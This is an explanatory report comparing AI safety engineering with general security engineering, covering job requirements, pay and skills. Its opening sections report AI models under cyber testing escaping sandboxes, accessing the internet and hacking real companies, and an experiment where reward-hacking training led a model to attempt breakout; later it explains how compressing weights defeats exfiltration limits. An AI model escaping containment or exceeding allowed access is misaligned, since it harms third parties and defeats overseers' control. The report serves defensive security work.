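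The configuration failed first. To prevent that, somebody has to try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before the test begins, which takes ordinary skill. Monitoring also failed. The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until late July. It had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six bad ones.

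Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's monitoring missed the problem because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks. Most tools flag the legitimate ones too, so reviewers face a large number of false alarms. This makes it hard to judge an agent's commands, but if a test is supposed to be sealed off, an alarm on any connection to an outside address would avoid the difficulty. Irregular also says that some tests need internet access to be realistic, and for those the engineer does have to judge what the agent is doing.

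How far the models were at fault is less clear. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It was still investigating whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their targets were real. This is hard to settle because the prompt falsely told the models they were offline, which gave them some reason to take a real website for a simulated one. Someone who knows how strongly a prompt affects a model would have been more likely to see that danger. Anthropic now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

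Cutting off internet access does not solve everything, because some tests give the model access on purpose. The same post mentions one by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet.

Meta's case looks similar to Anthropic's. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another organisation's service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said that the model also changed the victim's internal systems. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote in a letter that the disclosure raised questions about Meta's sandboxing, real-time detection and authorisation of tests with reduced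 safeguards. The misconfiguration alone doesn't explain why the model attacked the other organisation's service.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. It guessed a password in one case and used login details from public records in the other two, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google said the model had mistaken the websites for part of the test and had stopped each time before doing further damage. Google had not announced the incidents because, in its view, its safety checks had worked as intended. However, the model stopped only after it had entered the companies' systems, so whatever made it stop limited the damage but did not contain the model.

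Irregular has not said how many incidents there were in total. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who found three different explanations for the clash of names in the firm's account: human oversight, the obscurity of the real domain, and the possibility that somebody registered a matching domain after engineers had designed the test. Woodward points out that the account does not say which of these applied. Irregular's plan to recheck names continually would directly address only the problem of later registration.

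### A review before a cyber evaluation

After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. The review below combines these practices with checks for what went wrong at OpenAI and Irregular. The engineer should collect evidence from the actual environment shortly before the test, because a diagram or contract shows only the intended setup.

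| Item | Evidence that it holds |
|---|---|
| The sandbox can reach only the model's own interface | Attempts to connect to outside addresses fail from inside the sandbox, and the firewall's log shows the refusals |
| No supporting service offers a way round the network rules | A list of every service the sandbox can reach, with a failed attempt to reach the internet through each |
| Runs cannot communicate with each other | A tester leaves a file in one run and cannot find any trace of it from another |
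| The sandbox resists the model under test | A supervised trial in which the model tries to escape, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox |
| No useful credential is within reach | A search of the environment finds none, and the services refuse a credential from a finished run |
| The machine runs only approved software | It rejects a test package that an engineer has altered |
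| Every task has a solution | A record of somebody solving it in this environment, and a check that the target is running |
| Fictional names and addresses do not belong to anyone | A dated search of domain names and company names |
| The prompt states what is in and out of scope | A second person has compared it with the configuration |
| The monitor detects a breach of scope | An engineer stages a harmless breach, and the monitor ends the run and alerts a person |
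| Somebody on duty can stop everything | A timed drill, followed by a check that no process, account or credential remains |

Several of these checks need little knowledge of AI. The supervised escape attempt needs more, because the engineer has to judge whether the model tried as hard as it would in a real run. Even then, a few failed attempts are weak evidence of what would happen over thousands of runs. Checking that a task has a solution may also require an expert in the kind of flaw involved. If no one can solve the task, leaving it out is safer, even though the hardest tasks reveal the most about a strong model.

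Short deadlines are another obstacle. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, so a company that wants the whole review has to automate most of it or wait longer for the results.

### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines behind two layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the whole computer cluster. It has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. OpenAI aims to send notifications within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the worst case, an hour could pass between detection and the pause. In that time, 1,200 agents each running one command every ten seconds would run 432,000 commands.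 OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made this estimate after studying the incident. Its responders had also already found a serious compromise on 5 July, and the tests restarted two days later. Another alarm would have helped only if someone had then stopped the tests for longer.

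Anthropic built a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids the delay, though false alarms will also end some legitimate runs. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation.

Anthropic also studied where the behaviour comes from by training a model on 80 environments that models had exploited for undeserved rewards, or that reviewers had found open to such cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Another language model simulated the results of each command, so the experiment is evidence of what the model would attempt, but little evidence of whether it would have succeeded.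 The experiment supports the view that fixing faulty training tasks is safety work, which makes machine-learning engineers partly responsible for containment.

Anthropic's largest transfer of staff began in early April, before the July incidents, when its security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Among other changes, staff retired old shared services, made internal services verify each other's identity, and recorded more of what happens on each machine. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs.

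This suggests that good general engineers can do much of the work without a background in AI research. The evidence is limited, because Anthropic does not say how many of the 150 worked on security or how much help they needed from specialists. It does say that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, and extra engineers do little to protect a system that nobody has included in the threat model.

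### Protecting the weights

A sandbox protects the outside world from the model, but the model also needs protection from thieves. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. It defines each level by the attackers a company could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who take whatever opportunities they find |
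| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable state-level organisations, in their routine operations |
| 5 | The same kind of organisation when it gives the theft top priority |

RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing how many people can reach them. The scale was designed mainly with human attackers in mind, but an agent inside a company already works on the company's machines and may find new flaws in them. According to OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in its cloud system on 19 July and obtained authentication tokens for the service that stores its secrets. Weights should therefore have protection that still works if an agent takes over the test environment.

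It is hard to say where the leading laboratories now stand on RAND's scale. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing the theft of its models as a goal. By August, the company had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights, and had set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. OpenAI moved the weights of the research model and related models to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys. These measures follow RAND's advice, but neither company's August account states which level it has reached. An outsider cannot work that out from a list of measures, because a thief may need only one neglected route.

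### How much data to let out

Weights are large, so if a company limits how much data can leave the systems that hold them, a thief needs a long time to copy the whole model and the company has more chances to notice. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun using such limits. These limits are still useful when a cluster blocks outbound traffic by default, because it usually still allows traffic to a few approved destinations.

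Suppose a model has 500 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), so its files take up 1,000 GB. A security engineer limits outbound data to 50 GB a day, so stealing the files should take 20 days. Her team reviews outbound traffic every week and needs up to three more days to investigate, so it should discover the theft within ten days, when the thief has at most half the model.

A machine-learning engineer would point out that the thief could compress the weights before sending them. Rounding each weight to 4 bits makes the model a quarter of the size and often leaves it nearly as capable, so the thief could finish in five days, possibly before the weekly review.

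| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 50 GB a day | Daily limit that makes it take 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 1,000 GB | 20 days | 50 GB |
| 8-bit weights | 500 GB | 10 days | 25 GB |
| 4-bit weights | 250 GB | 5 days | 12.5 GB |
| A small adapter | 1 GB | About 29 minutes | 0.05 GB |

The last row applies to a company that starts from a model anyone can download and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. A thief needs to steal only the adapter, so a daily limit offers almost no protection.

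To choose a limit, the company has to know how far someone could compress its model before it stopped being worth stealing. Its engineers can find out by compressing the model themselves and testing the result. They should repeat this when better compression methods appear, because the old limit may then be too high.

The limit must also allow legitimate traffic. At about four bytes per token, 12.5 GB is roughly three billion tokens of text, and a popular service may send its customers more than that in a day. The company could count customer replies separately and apply the strict limit to everything else, but it would then need to prevent anyone from disguising weights as replies.

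Even a well-chosen limit protects only large files. One of the private files that OpenAI's agents downloaded during the July break-in was 731 MB. Under a limit of 12.5 GB a day, an attacker could send out a file of that size in less than an hour and a half, and a stolen password in a fraction of a second.

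## What employers require, compared with general security engineering

Setting a sensible limit on outgoing data took engineers who knew how to monitor a network and engineers who knew how far a thief could compress a model. Employers usually advertise for experience in either security or machine learning and treat the other as a bonus. Which one they require depends on what the person would build.

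### Seven advertisements

An engineer in OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Agent Security* role would build defences around AI agents, such as sandboxes and controls on identity and network access. OpenAI wants deep expertise in isolation, including containers and kernel hardening, as well as experience with network security and at least one big cloud provider. It describes familiarity with AI-specific security problems as "nice-to-have but valuable".

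OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* would design safeguards that stop customers from using the company's models for serious cyberattacks. OpenAI looks for experience with deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) and transformers, and familiarity with training and fine-tuning language models. It lists background knowledge of cybersecurity only as "nice to have".

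The British government splits the work in much the same way. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* would make the cloud platform on which researchers test models secure by default, for example by signing software and managing secrets. The institute says that applicants need not be career security specialists, and it expects them to learn more about security on the job. A practical understanding of AI risks is desirable but not required. The institute's Misuse Red Team puts research on language models ahead of red-teaming experience, and also looks for publications in leading machine-learning conferences or journals.

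Anthropic's *Research Engineer* post on the Cybersecurity RL team is the only one of the seven whose main list includes experience in both fields. The engineer would create reinforcement learning (RL) tasks that make models better at writing secure code and repairing flaws. The introduction is less strict. It asks for expertise in cybersecurity with "interest or experience" in training safe models, so a security expert who is interested in that training but has never done it might qualify. The job is a borderline case of AI safety work because its main aim is to make the model more capable.

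Anthropic's *Application Security Engineer* role is much closer to an ordinary security job. The engineer would review designs, make sure developers fix vulnerabilities, and run the programme that pays outsiders for reporting them. Anthropic looks for at least five years' experience and counts familiarity with prompt injection or data poisoning as a bonus.

The last post is for an Offensive Security Engineer at The Alan Turing Institute in London. Offensive security means finding and exploiting weaknesses with permission. This engineer would build the environments in which researchers study AI-enabled attacks. The institute wants someone who knows enough about AI methods to see how they change an attack. Deep knowledge of machine learning is "welcome but not required".

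In the table below, "required" means that the employer put a skill in its main list, and "preferred" means that the employer listed it as a bonus. "Required" is a little too strong, because OpenAI heads one of its main lists "You might thrive in this role if you", and the AI Security Institute describes its red-team list as examples, not as everything it expects from one applicant.

| Post | Software engineering | Cloud and isolation | Offensive security | Model training | Machine-learning research record | Safety motivation |
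|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Agent Security | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| OpenAI, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks | Required | Absent | Preferred (any cybersecurity) | Required | Absent | Required |
| AI Security Institute, Security | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required |
| AI Security Institute, Misuse Red Team | Required (research code) | Absent | Preferred | Required (or other research on language models) | Required | Required ("sense of mission") |
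| Anthropic, Cybersecurity RL | Required | Absent | Preferred (cybersecurity research required) | Preferred (machine learning required) | Absent | Required |
| Anthropic, Application Security | Preferred | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The Alan Turing Institute, Offensive Security | Required | Required | Required | Preferred | Absent | Absent |

Software engineering is the closest thing to a common requirement. Anthropic lists it as a bonus for its Application Security post, but even that job involves writing security tools.

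None of the main lists of requirements combines cloud and isolation skills with model training. An engineer with only one of these skill sets can therefore apply for most of these jobs, but someone then has to help the two groups of engineers work together. OpenAI includes this in its Agent Security job, which involves working daily with research, safety and infrastructure teams.

A research record matters less than one might expect. OpenAI does not ask for publications even for the post it calls "Researcher". The AI Security Institute says its research scientists typically choose the questions and design the experiments, while its research engineers build the systems that run them. It associates a strong publication record mainly with the scientists.

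OpenAI and Anthropic want a commitment to safety from applicants who would train models or build safeguards, but do not list it for their two security engineer roles. The AI Security Institute does list it for its security engineer role. It is hard to know how much weight any of them gives this in practice, since an applicant can easily claim to care about safety.

Employers may also have requirements that applicants cannot meet by studying. The AI Security Institute's security post requires a British government clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in the UK for five years. The Alan Turing Institute requires eligibility for a stricter clearance and asks whether applicants have lived in the UK for ten years.

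### What the jobs pay

| Post | Closing date | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Agent Security | Undated | $266,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks | Undated | $380,000–$500,000 |
| AI Security Institute, Security | 19 July 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 for most offers |
| AI Security Institute, Misuse Red Team | 30 September 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 for most offers |
| Anthropic, Cybersecurity RL | Undated | $300,000–$405,000 |
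| Anthropic, Application Security | Undated | $300,000–$405,000 |
| The Alan Turing Institute, Offensive Security | 28 June 2026 | £45,505–£51,465 |

The two companies also offer equity. At OpenAI, the midpoint of the pay range is about 24 per cent higher for the post that requires machine learning than for the one that requires isolation. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute each advertise one range for both their posts, so these figures do not show that machine learning generally pays better than security.

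At the AI Security Institute, a technical allowance makes up nearly half of the highest salary. The institute says it pays this because the role needs in-depth expertise in AI safety and advanced AI architectures. It gives the same reason for the security post, where even a practical understanding of AI risks is optional. This explanation is probably standard text, so the list of skills is a better guide for applicants.

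These seven advertisements were chosen for contrast, so they illustrate the range of requirements but are not a representative sample. All four employers work on AI, and the undated vacancies may have closed. An advertisement also describes the person an employer hopes to hire, who may differ from the person it does hire.

### The wider market for security engineers

Ullah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?*, studied a much larger number of ordinary security jobs. They collected 12,161 advertisements from four job sites between 29 June and 10 July 2022 and counted how many mentioned particular skills. They also analysed 49,002 posts on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other questions. Their main counts, without the Stack Overflow posts, were:

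| Skill | Advertisements that mention it |
|---|---|
| Communication | 1,039 |
| Information security | 966 |
| Information technology | 610 |
| Security clearance | 561 |
| Project management | 493 |
| Incident response | 471 |
| Vulnerability management | 438 |
| Network security | 365 |
| Cloud security | 301 |
| Software development | 300 |

None of the 20 technical skills that Ullah and colleagues ranked concerns AI. They collected the job advertisements some months before ChatGPT appeared. The study is therefore a reasonable baseline for security work before language models, but it cannot show what employers want now.

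The counts are also surprisingly low. Fewer than one advertisement in ten mentions communication, though most employers probably want engineers who can explain a problem. Azamnouri, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, had two people and a language model read 500 machine-learning job postings for context, and found that 72.2 per cent asked for communication skills. About a quarter of these requirements were only implied, for instance by a duty to explain solutions to people without technical training. A keyword search would miss those, but the explicit requirements would still come to about 54 per cent of the postings. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as differences in the kinds of job or the way Ullah and colleagues matched phrases. Their ranking of skills is probably more useful than their percentages.

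Ullah and colleagues report that employers expect a professional certification in 50.2 per cent of the advertisements. This figure may be unreliable, because the totals in their tables of certifications and technical skills are identical, which looks like a copying error. Still, certifications clearly matter in ordinary security hiring, while none of the seven AI-related advertisements mentions one.

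The finding that Java is the most important programming language is based on how often Java comes up in security posts on Stack Overflow, not on what employers ask for. People may ask about a language because it causes them trouble. Where the seven advertisements name a language for the main work, it is usually Python.

### What counts as an AI skill

Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) gives more recent figures from the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies that includes Google, IBM and Microsoft. Between October 2025 and March 2026, an average of 28.5 per cent of cybersecurity job postings in the G7 countries asked for AI skills, up from 14.2 per cent in the same months a year earlier.

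The consortium describes these as postings that "require" AI skills, but it identified them by searching for keywords. It followed the method of Indeed Hiring Lab's AI Tracker, which counts any posting that mentions artificial intelligence or one of a set of related terms. By that measure, 4.2 per cent of all postings on the job site Indeed mentioned AI at the end of 2025. Security employers therefore seem to mention AI far more often than employers in general, though the two figures may not cover the same countries.

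A job advertisement can mention AI without requiring AI skills. In a study based on nearly 600 keywords, Indeed Hiring Lab found that employers use general terms such as "AI" much more often than specific ones such as "LLM" (large language model). According to HR Dive's report on Indeed's research, about a quarter of the American postings that mention AI do not make clear how the employee would use it, and 14 per cent mention using AI in recruitment. Anthropic's advertisement for an application security engineer, for example, refers applicants to the company's rules on using AI in applications. If a bank's advertisement for a firewall engineer included a similar sentence, a keyword search might count the job as requiring AI skills.

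An employer may genuinely require AI skills that have nothing to do with protecting AI. An analyst who has a chatbot summarise the night's alerts needs to know when to distrust a summary. An engineer who stops a stranger's email from taking over the office's AI assistant needs to know how instructions reach the model and what the model is allowed to do. Both requirements would count equally towards the 28.5 per cent, although only the engineer's involves securing AI.

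Cisco gives a breakdown for a narrower group, the postings that its partners tagged as concerning AI agents:

| Skill | Share of agent-tagged postings |
|---|---|
| Automation with Python | 55% |
| Writing prompts and choosing what the model reads | 46% |
| Security of AI models | 42% |
| Coordinating several agents | 38% |
| Running models in production | 34% |
| AI red-teaming | 27% |
| Model governance and evaluation | 24% |

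Even among these fairly specialised jobs, only 42 per cent involve securing a model, and about a quarter involve attacking one. If that 42 per cent held for every posting with an AI skill, about 12 per cent of all cybersecurity postings would involve model security. The real figure is probably lower, because employers who only want someone to use a chatbot are less likely to mention agents.

### Seniority and the pay premium

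According to Cisco, postings with a senior title grew by 65 per cent in the six months to March 2026, compared with the same months a year earlier. Postings with a junior title grew by 5.9 per cent, and all cybersecurity postings by 9.5 per cent. SiliconANGLE's *AI skills in cybersecurity job postings doubled as junior hiring stalls* (2026) presents this as bad news for beginners.

Senior titles account for only 6.7 per cent of postings and junior titles for 0.7 per cent. Total postings grew by 9.5 per cent, so the 92.6 per cent with neither label must have grown by roughly 5.5 to 7 per cent, depending on whether the shares describe the start or the end of the year. Junior postings therefore grew about as fast as most others, while the growth in senior postings stands out. Some of that growth may be a change in labels, since Cisco concedes that a job title is partly a marketing choice. The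 consortium would have preferred to compare the years of experience required, but many postings do not state them, and only one of the seven advertisements does.

The consortium also reports that American cybersecurity postings with AI skills advertise a median salary 14.9 per cent higher than cybersecurity postings overall, and concludes that "the premium is real". Learning about AI may not raise an engineer's pay by that much, however. Jobs that mention AI may also be more senior, or more often at rich technology companies, and the comparison does not separate these effects from the effect of AI skills.

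Surveys of managers give broadly similar results. For *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity*, Cisco asked 8,000 security leaders what they find hardest to get in entry-level candidates. Experience with AI agents came first at 49 per cent, but technical depth in cybersecurity followed at 48 per cent and human skills at 45 per cent, so the shortage of AI experience hardly stands out. Asked about 2030, 53 per cent ranked securing complex, autonomous AI systems as the top skill a beginner will need. That is a clearer sign of demand for the work described here, though it is a forecast.

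The training company SANS and its certification body GIAC surveyed about 1,000 people for their 2026 workforce report. In SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), 60 per cent of organisations say their teams lack the right skills to defend against current threats, and 27 per cent report breaches directly tied to such gaps. In GIAC's *Cybersecurity Workforce Study Reports*, 74 per cent say AI has affected the size of security teams or the roles in them, and 64 per cent use certifications to check skills. SANS and GIAC sell courses and certifications, so they have an interest in finding that staff need more of both. The headline results do not show whether the missing skill is using AI, securing it, or something unrelated to AI.

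The evidence on junior jobs conflicts a little. SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026) reports that SANS's leaders said at a conference that AI is mostly reducing entry-level roles, whereas the consortium found slightly more junior postings than a year before. Both could be right, since some companies can cut existing jobs while others advertise new ones.

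### How the NICE Framework describes AI security

The American standards agency NIST maintains the NICE Framework, a catalogue of short statements that each describe one task, skill or piece of knowledge used in cybersecurity work. Employers and colleges use it to write job descriptions and courses. The framework groups some of the statements into competency areas, one of which is AI security.

NIST has changed what the area covers. The version 2.0.0 wording, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA reproduces, covers securing AI against cyberattacks, keeping it "adequately contained where it is used", and dealing with AI or users that have malicious intent. That is a fair summary of an AI safety engineer's security work.

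In December 2025, NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) replaced the earlier description of the AI security area with a broader one. The area now covers understanding AI systems and using them "in a secure manner that maximizes AI's benefits while minimizing potential negative risks". The description no longer mentions containment or malicious AI. An office worker who keeps customer records out of a public chatbot would fit the new wording about as well as an engineer who builds a sandbox. The next release, NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), came out on 28 April 2026 and does not list AI security among the areas it updates.

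The December release also gave the area its first detailed contents, 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. NIST wrote 38 new statements and took the other 52 from its existing cybersecurity framework. By this rough measure, nearly 60 per cent of what NIST expects people to know or be able to do in AI security was already in that framework. The share might be smaller for an engineer who works on containment, because the area is now meant for a wider audience.

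### What carries over and what is new

The advertisements and the tasks they describe suggest this comparison:

| Part of the job | General security engineering | AI safety engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Considers criminals, states and insiders | Considers the same people, and a model that may fail or work against its operators |
| Permissions and isolation | Confine people and programs | Confine an agent that may keep looking for a way out |
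| Software supply chain | Covers packages, build systems and updates | Also covers training data and model weights |
| Testing | Finds a flaw and shows how to reproduce it | Measures how often an attack works and how often a safeguard refuses honest requests |
| Repair | Corrects the code and confirms that the flaw has gone | Lowers the failure rate, limits the damage and retests after each change to the model |
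| Incident response | Finds the intruder, shuts him out and restores the system | May find no intruder and have to look for the cause in training, prompts or tools |
| Evidence of skill | Often includes certifications | Leans on working code, experiments or publications |

Most of the skills in the first three rows carry over from general security engineering. An engineer with years of experience restricting cloud accounts, signing software and separating networks could join the AI Security Institute's security team and do useful work in the first week. She would have to learn that a file of model weights needs as much protection as a master password, but she would already know how to protect it.

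Machine learning is the most obvious skill to add to general security engineering, and how much an engineer needs depends on which part of the system they can change. They also need statistics, which is easier to overlook. SANS (2026) surveyed 536 practitioners and recommended that security teams judge AI tools by precision and recall instead of by how many they have deployed. Precision is the share of a tool's alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that it catches. Machine-learning engineers use these measures every day, but a security engineer may never have calculated them when buying tools.

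The safeguards post at OpenAI also requires judgement similar to that used in product design. The researcher would weigh how many attacks a measure covers against the delay it causes, the loss of usefulness and the effect on customers' privacy. Security engineers make similar trade-offs, but usually when deciding who may do something. Safeguards on a model often depend on judging what a person intends, and a student, a defender and a thief might all use the same words to ask how a piece of malware works.

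Formal credentials and audit work appear to matter less than in general security engineering. SANS reports that the share of organisations hiring because of regulation rose from 40 to 95 per cent, so the general market seems to be moving towards compliance. Of the seven posts, only the AI Security Institute's security engineer would spend noticeable time mapping controls to standards, and the institute wants software to do most of that. Audit work could quickly become more important if governments start to require audits of AI companies.

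### Differences in kind

Three features of the work have no close equivalent in most general security jobs, and they affect how an engineer decides whether she has finished.

The same attack on a model may work on one attempt and fail on the next. At Anthropic, the application security engineer checks the flaws that outsiders report and decides which deserve payment. If someone reports an attack that works 2 per cent of the time and she tries it 20 times, there is about a 67 per cent chance that every attempt will fail. She might then reject a valid report and leave a working attack in place. She needs a rule for how many times to try an attack and how high its success rate must be for the report to count.

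A flaw in a model also can't be patched in the usual sense. Vulnerability management, which 438 of the advertisements in Ullah and colleagues' study mention, usually means listing known flaws, ranking them, having developers correct them and crossing them off. A model has no faulty line of code to correct, and more training may stop only one wording of an attack, so the flaw can never be fully crossed off. A manager who judges the team by the number of flaws it has closed will be misled. Phishing poses a similar problem, since no update prevents employees from believing a convincing email. Security teams respond by limiting what one deceived employee can do, and the same approach works for models.

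Finally, harm can occur without an intruder. Incident response plans typically assume a break-in, so the team looks for the way in, changes passwords and removes whatever the intruder left behind. Changing passwords doesn't help if a coding agent deletes a database while carrying out a user's request. The team has to find out whether the cause was the prompt, an unnecessary permission or a behavior the model learned in training. General security engineers also deal with accidents, such as a faulty update that takes down a website, but they can usually trace these to a change somebody made.

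Cisco describes the emerging job of AI forensics expert, which involves investigating AI systems after they fail or cause harm. These experts examine training data, model weights, past prompts and records of the model's output, rather than the disk copies or recorded network traffic that an ordinary investigator would examine. The job is still rare, and the description is based on 197 postings from across the G7 in a year.

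### Is the work mostly conventional security?

Some people in the industry think companies should worry less about AI and more about doing ordinary security properly. Cisco advises that before leaders start AI-specific work, they should know which machines and accounts they have, verify everyone who connects, and install updates. It also cites a 2025 IBM study in which 97 per cent of the organisations that had suffered an AI-related security incident lacked basic access controls for AI.

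IBM's 97 per cent figure does not show that a lack of such controls causes incidents, because Cisco gives no matching figure for organisations without an incident. The break-ins during cyber evaluations in 2026 are better evidence. Irregular's test environments had an open internet connection, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a shared package server. Security engineers could have prevented both without training a model. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026), a guide from an industry coalition, is likewise written for security practitioners who now have AI systems to protect.

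The advertisements support this view for some jobs and contradict it for others. OpenAI's agent security engineer, the AI Security Institute's security engineer and Anthropic's application security engineer would mostly do conventional work, since AI knowledge is optional for all three. The view is wrong for people who build safeguards or attack them. For a job stopping cyber misuse, OpenAI would rather hire a deep-learning specialist who knows little about hacking than a hacker who has never trained a model. That requirement, and pay of up to $500,000, suggest that the job is not mostly conventional security.

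Even in the more conventional jobs, the time an engineer spends on a subject is a poor guide to how much it matters. She might spend 48 weeks of the year on networks and cloud accounts and only a few on anything specific to models. But if she sets the limit on outgoing data without knowing that a thief can compress the model's weights, she may set it too high to prevent the theft, even if the rest of her work is sound. She does not need to know how to compress a model herself, as long as she knows to ask a colleague who does.

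An applicant can usually tell which sort of job it is by reading the duties before the list of skills. If the duties include changing network rules, accounts and build systems, the employer mainly wants a security engineer, whatever the job title. If they include training classifiers, writing evaluations or designing training tasks, knowledge of security alone will probably not be enough.

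## Learning the second field, or hiring people who know it

Few engineers know both fields. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. Of these, 82 per cent said they knew machine learning, but only about 30 per cent said they knew security as well. Just 17 per cent also said they knew adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can deceive, corrupt or copy learned models.

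A company that needs both skills can teach a security engineer machine learning or teach a machine-learning engineer security. It can also hire specialists in each and make sure they understand one another.

### Is security harder to learn?

In its 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours argues for starting with security people, because most people will find it much easier to pick up the relevant AI context than to build enough security skill. It calls a basic understanding of AI systems helpful but "emphatically not required", because an engineer can teach herself or learn on the job. The security mindset takes longer to develop, and 80,000 Hours considers the problems too urgent to wait for AI specialists to develop it. It also says that most leaders in AI safety have little hands-on security experience and sometimes reinvent existing methods without knowing it.

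80,000 Hours gives no figures to support this, and the comparison is a little unfair because it sets a conceptual grasp of AI against a working skill in security. Learning how a transformer works is certainly quicker than learning to defend a network, but learning what a firewall does is also quicker than learning to train a good classifier.

80,000 Hours' advice fits jobs in cloud security, application security and agent isolation much better than jobs on AI misuse. The advertisements for OpenAI's cyber misuse job and the AI Security Institute's Misuse Red Team put experience with language models first, so a security expert who had learned nothing about AI would probably get neither job. 80,000 Hours partly allows for this by saying that research is especially valuable from people who combine hands-on security experience with an understanding of modern machine learning, and that the shortage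 of such people is among the field's most acute.

| Task | Who should start | What that person must learn or ask a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a test environment | Security engineer | How a model may search for a way out, and how its prompt affects what it does |
| Protecting model weights | Security engineer | How far a thief could compress them |
| Limiting an agent's permissions | Security engineer | Why a model may obey text that it should only read |
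| Training a classifier to screen requests | Machine-learning engineer | How attackers change their methods after a failure |
| Looking for backdoors in a model | Machine-learning engineer | How an outsider could get material into the training data |
| Attacking a safeguard | One of each | How to measure a success rate, and how to get past the software around the model |

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for putting security first. In it, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked what the field most needs. At least four of the ten needs they scored as most important are mainly security engineering, including finer control over what agents may do and tamper-resistant hardware for model weights. Only one, teaching AI systems to write more secure code, clearly requires people who train models. Most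 of the others concern policy and coordination.

Three of the people who wrote the report work for Irregular, the evaluation firm whose misconfigured environments led to several of the break-ins in 2026. They disclose that the firm could profit if people follow the recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The ranking also shows what leaders want done, which is not quite the same as showing which skill is harder to learn.

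### What each group tends to miss

Researchers were studying these gaps before the current language models existed. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) spoke to people responsible for machine learning and for security at 28 organisations. Only five organisations reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones to secure their models.

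A flawless machine-learning library can still produce a model that an attacker can fool, since much of the weakness comes from the data and the training. Many of the security analysts assumed that popular libraries already resisted such attacks because they came from large companies, which is a sensible reason to trust an encryption library but not a machine-learning one.

The machine-learning side had a different blind spot. In the 15 interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), the 13 people who mentioned any defence all named an ordinary one, such as passwords or encryption. Only eight interviews included a defence against attacks on the model itself.

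Knowing about adversarial machine learning seems to change what people worry about. Grosse and colleagues found that participants who knew the field rated attacks on models as more relevant to their work. But greater concern is not necessarily better judgement. About 17 per cent of participants had seen somebody get round an AI system, but only five people described something that the researchers classed as an attack on machine learning, and two of those five doubted that it was deliberate.

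Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, asked why so few companies defend their models. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing site Upwork, without mentioning security, and interviewed them. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. Several thought security had nothing to do with their field.

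But ignorance was only part of the problem. Machine-learning and security teams hardly spoke to each other, and it was often unclear who was supposed to defend the model. Clients and managers, who set the requirements, rarely knew enough to ask for a defence. A company that sends its data scientists on a course and changes nothing else may therefore gain little. Freelancers may differ from employees, though, and Mink and colleagues do not generalise from their sample.

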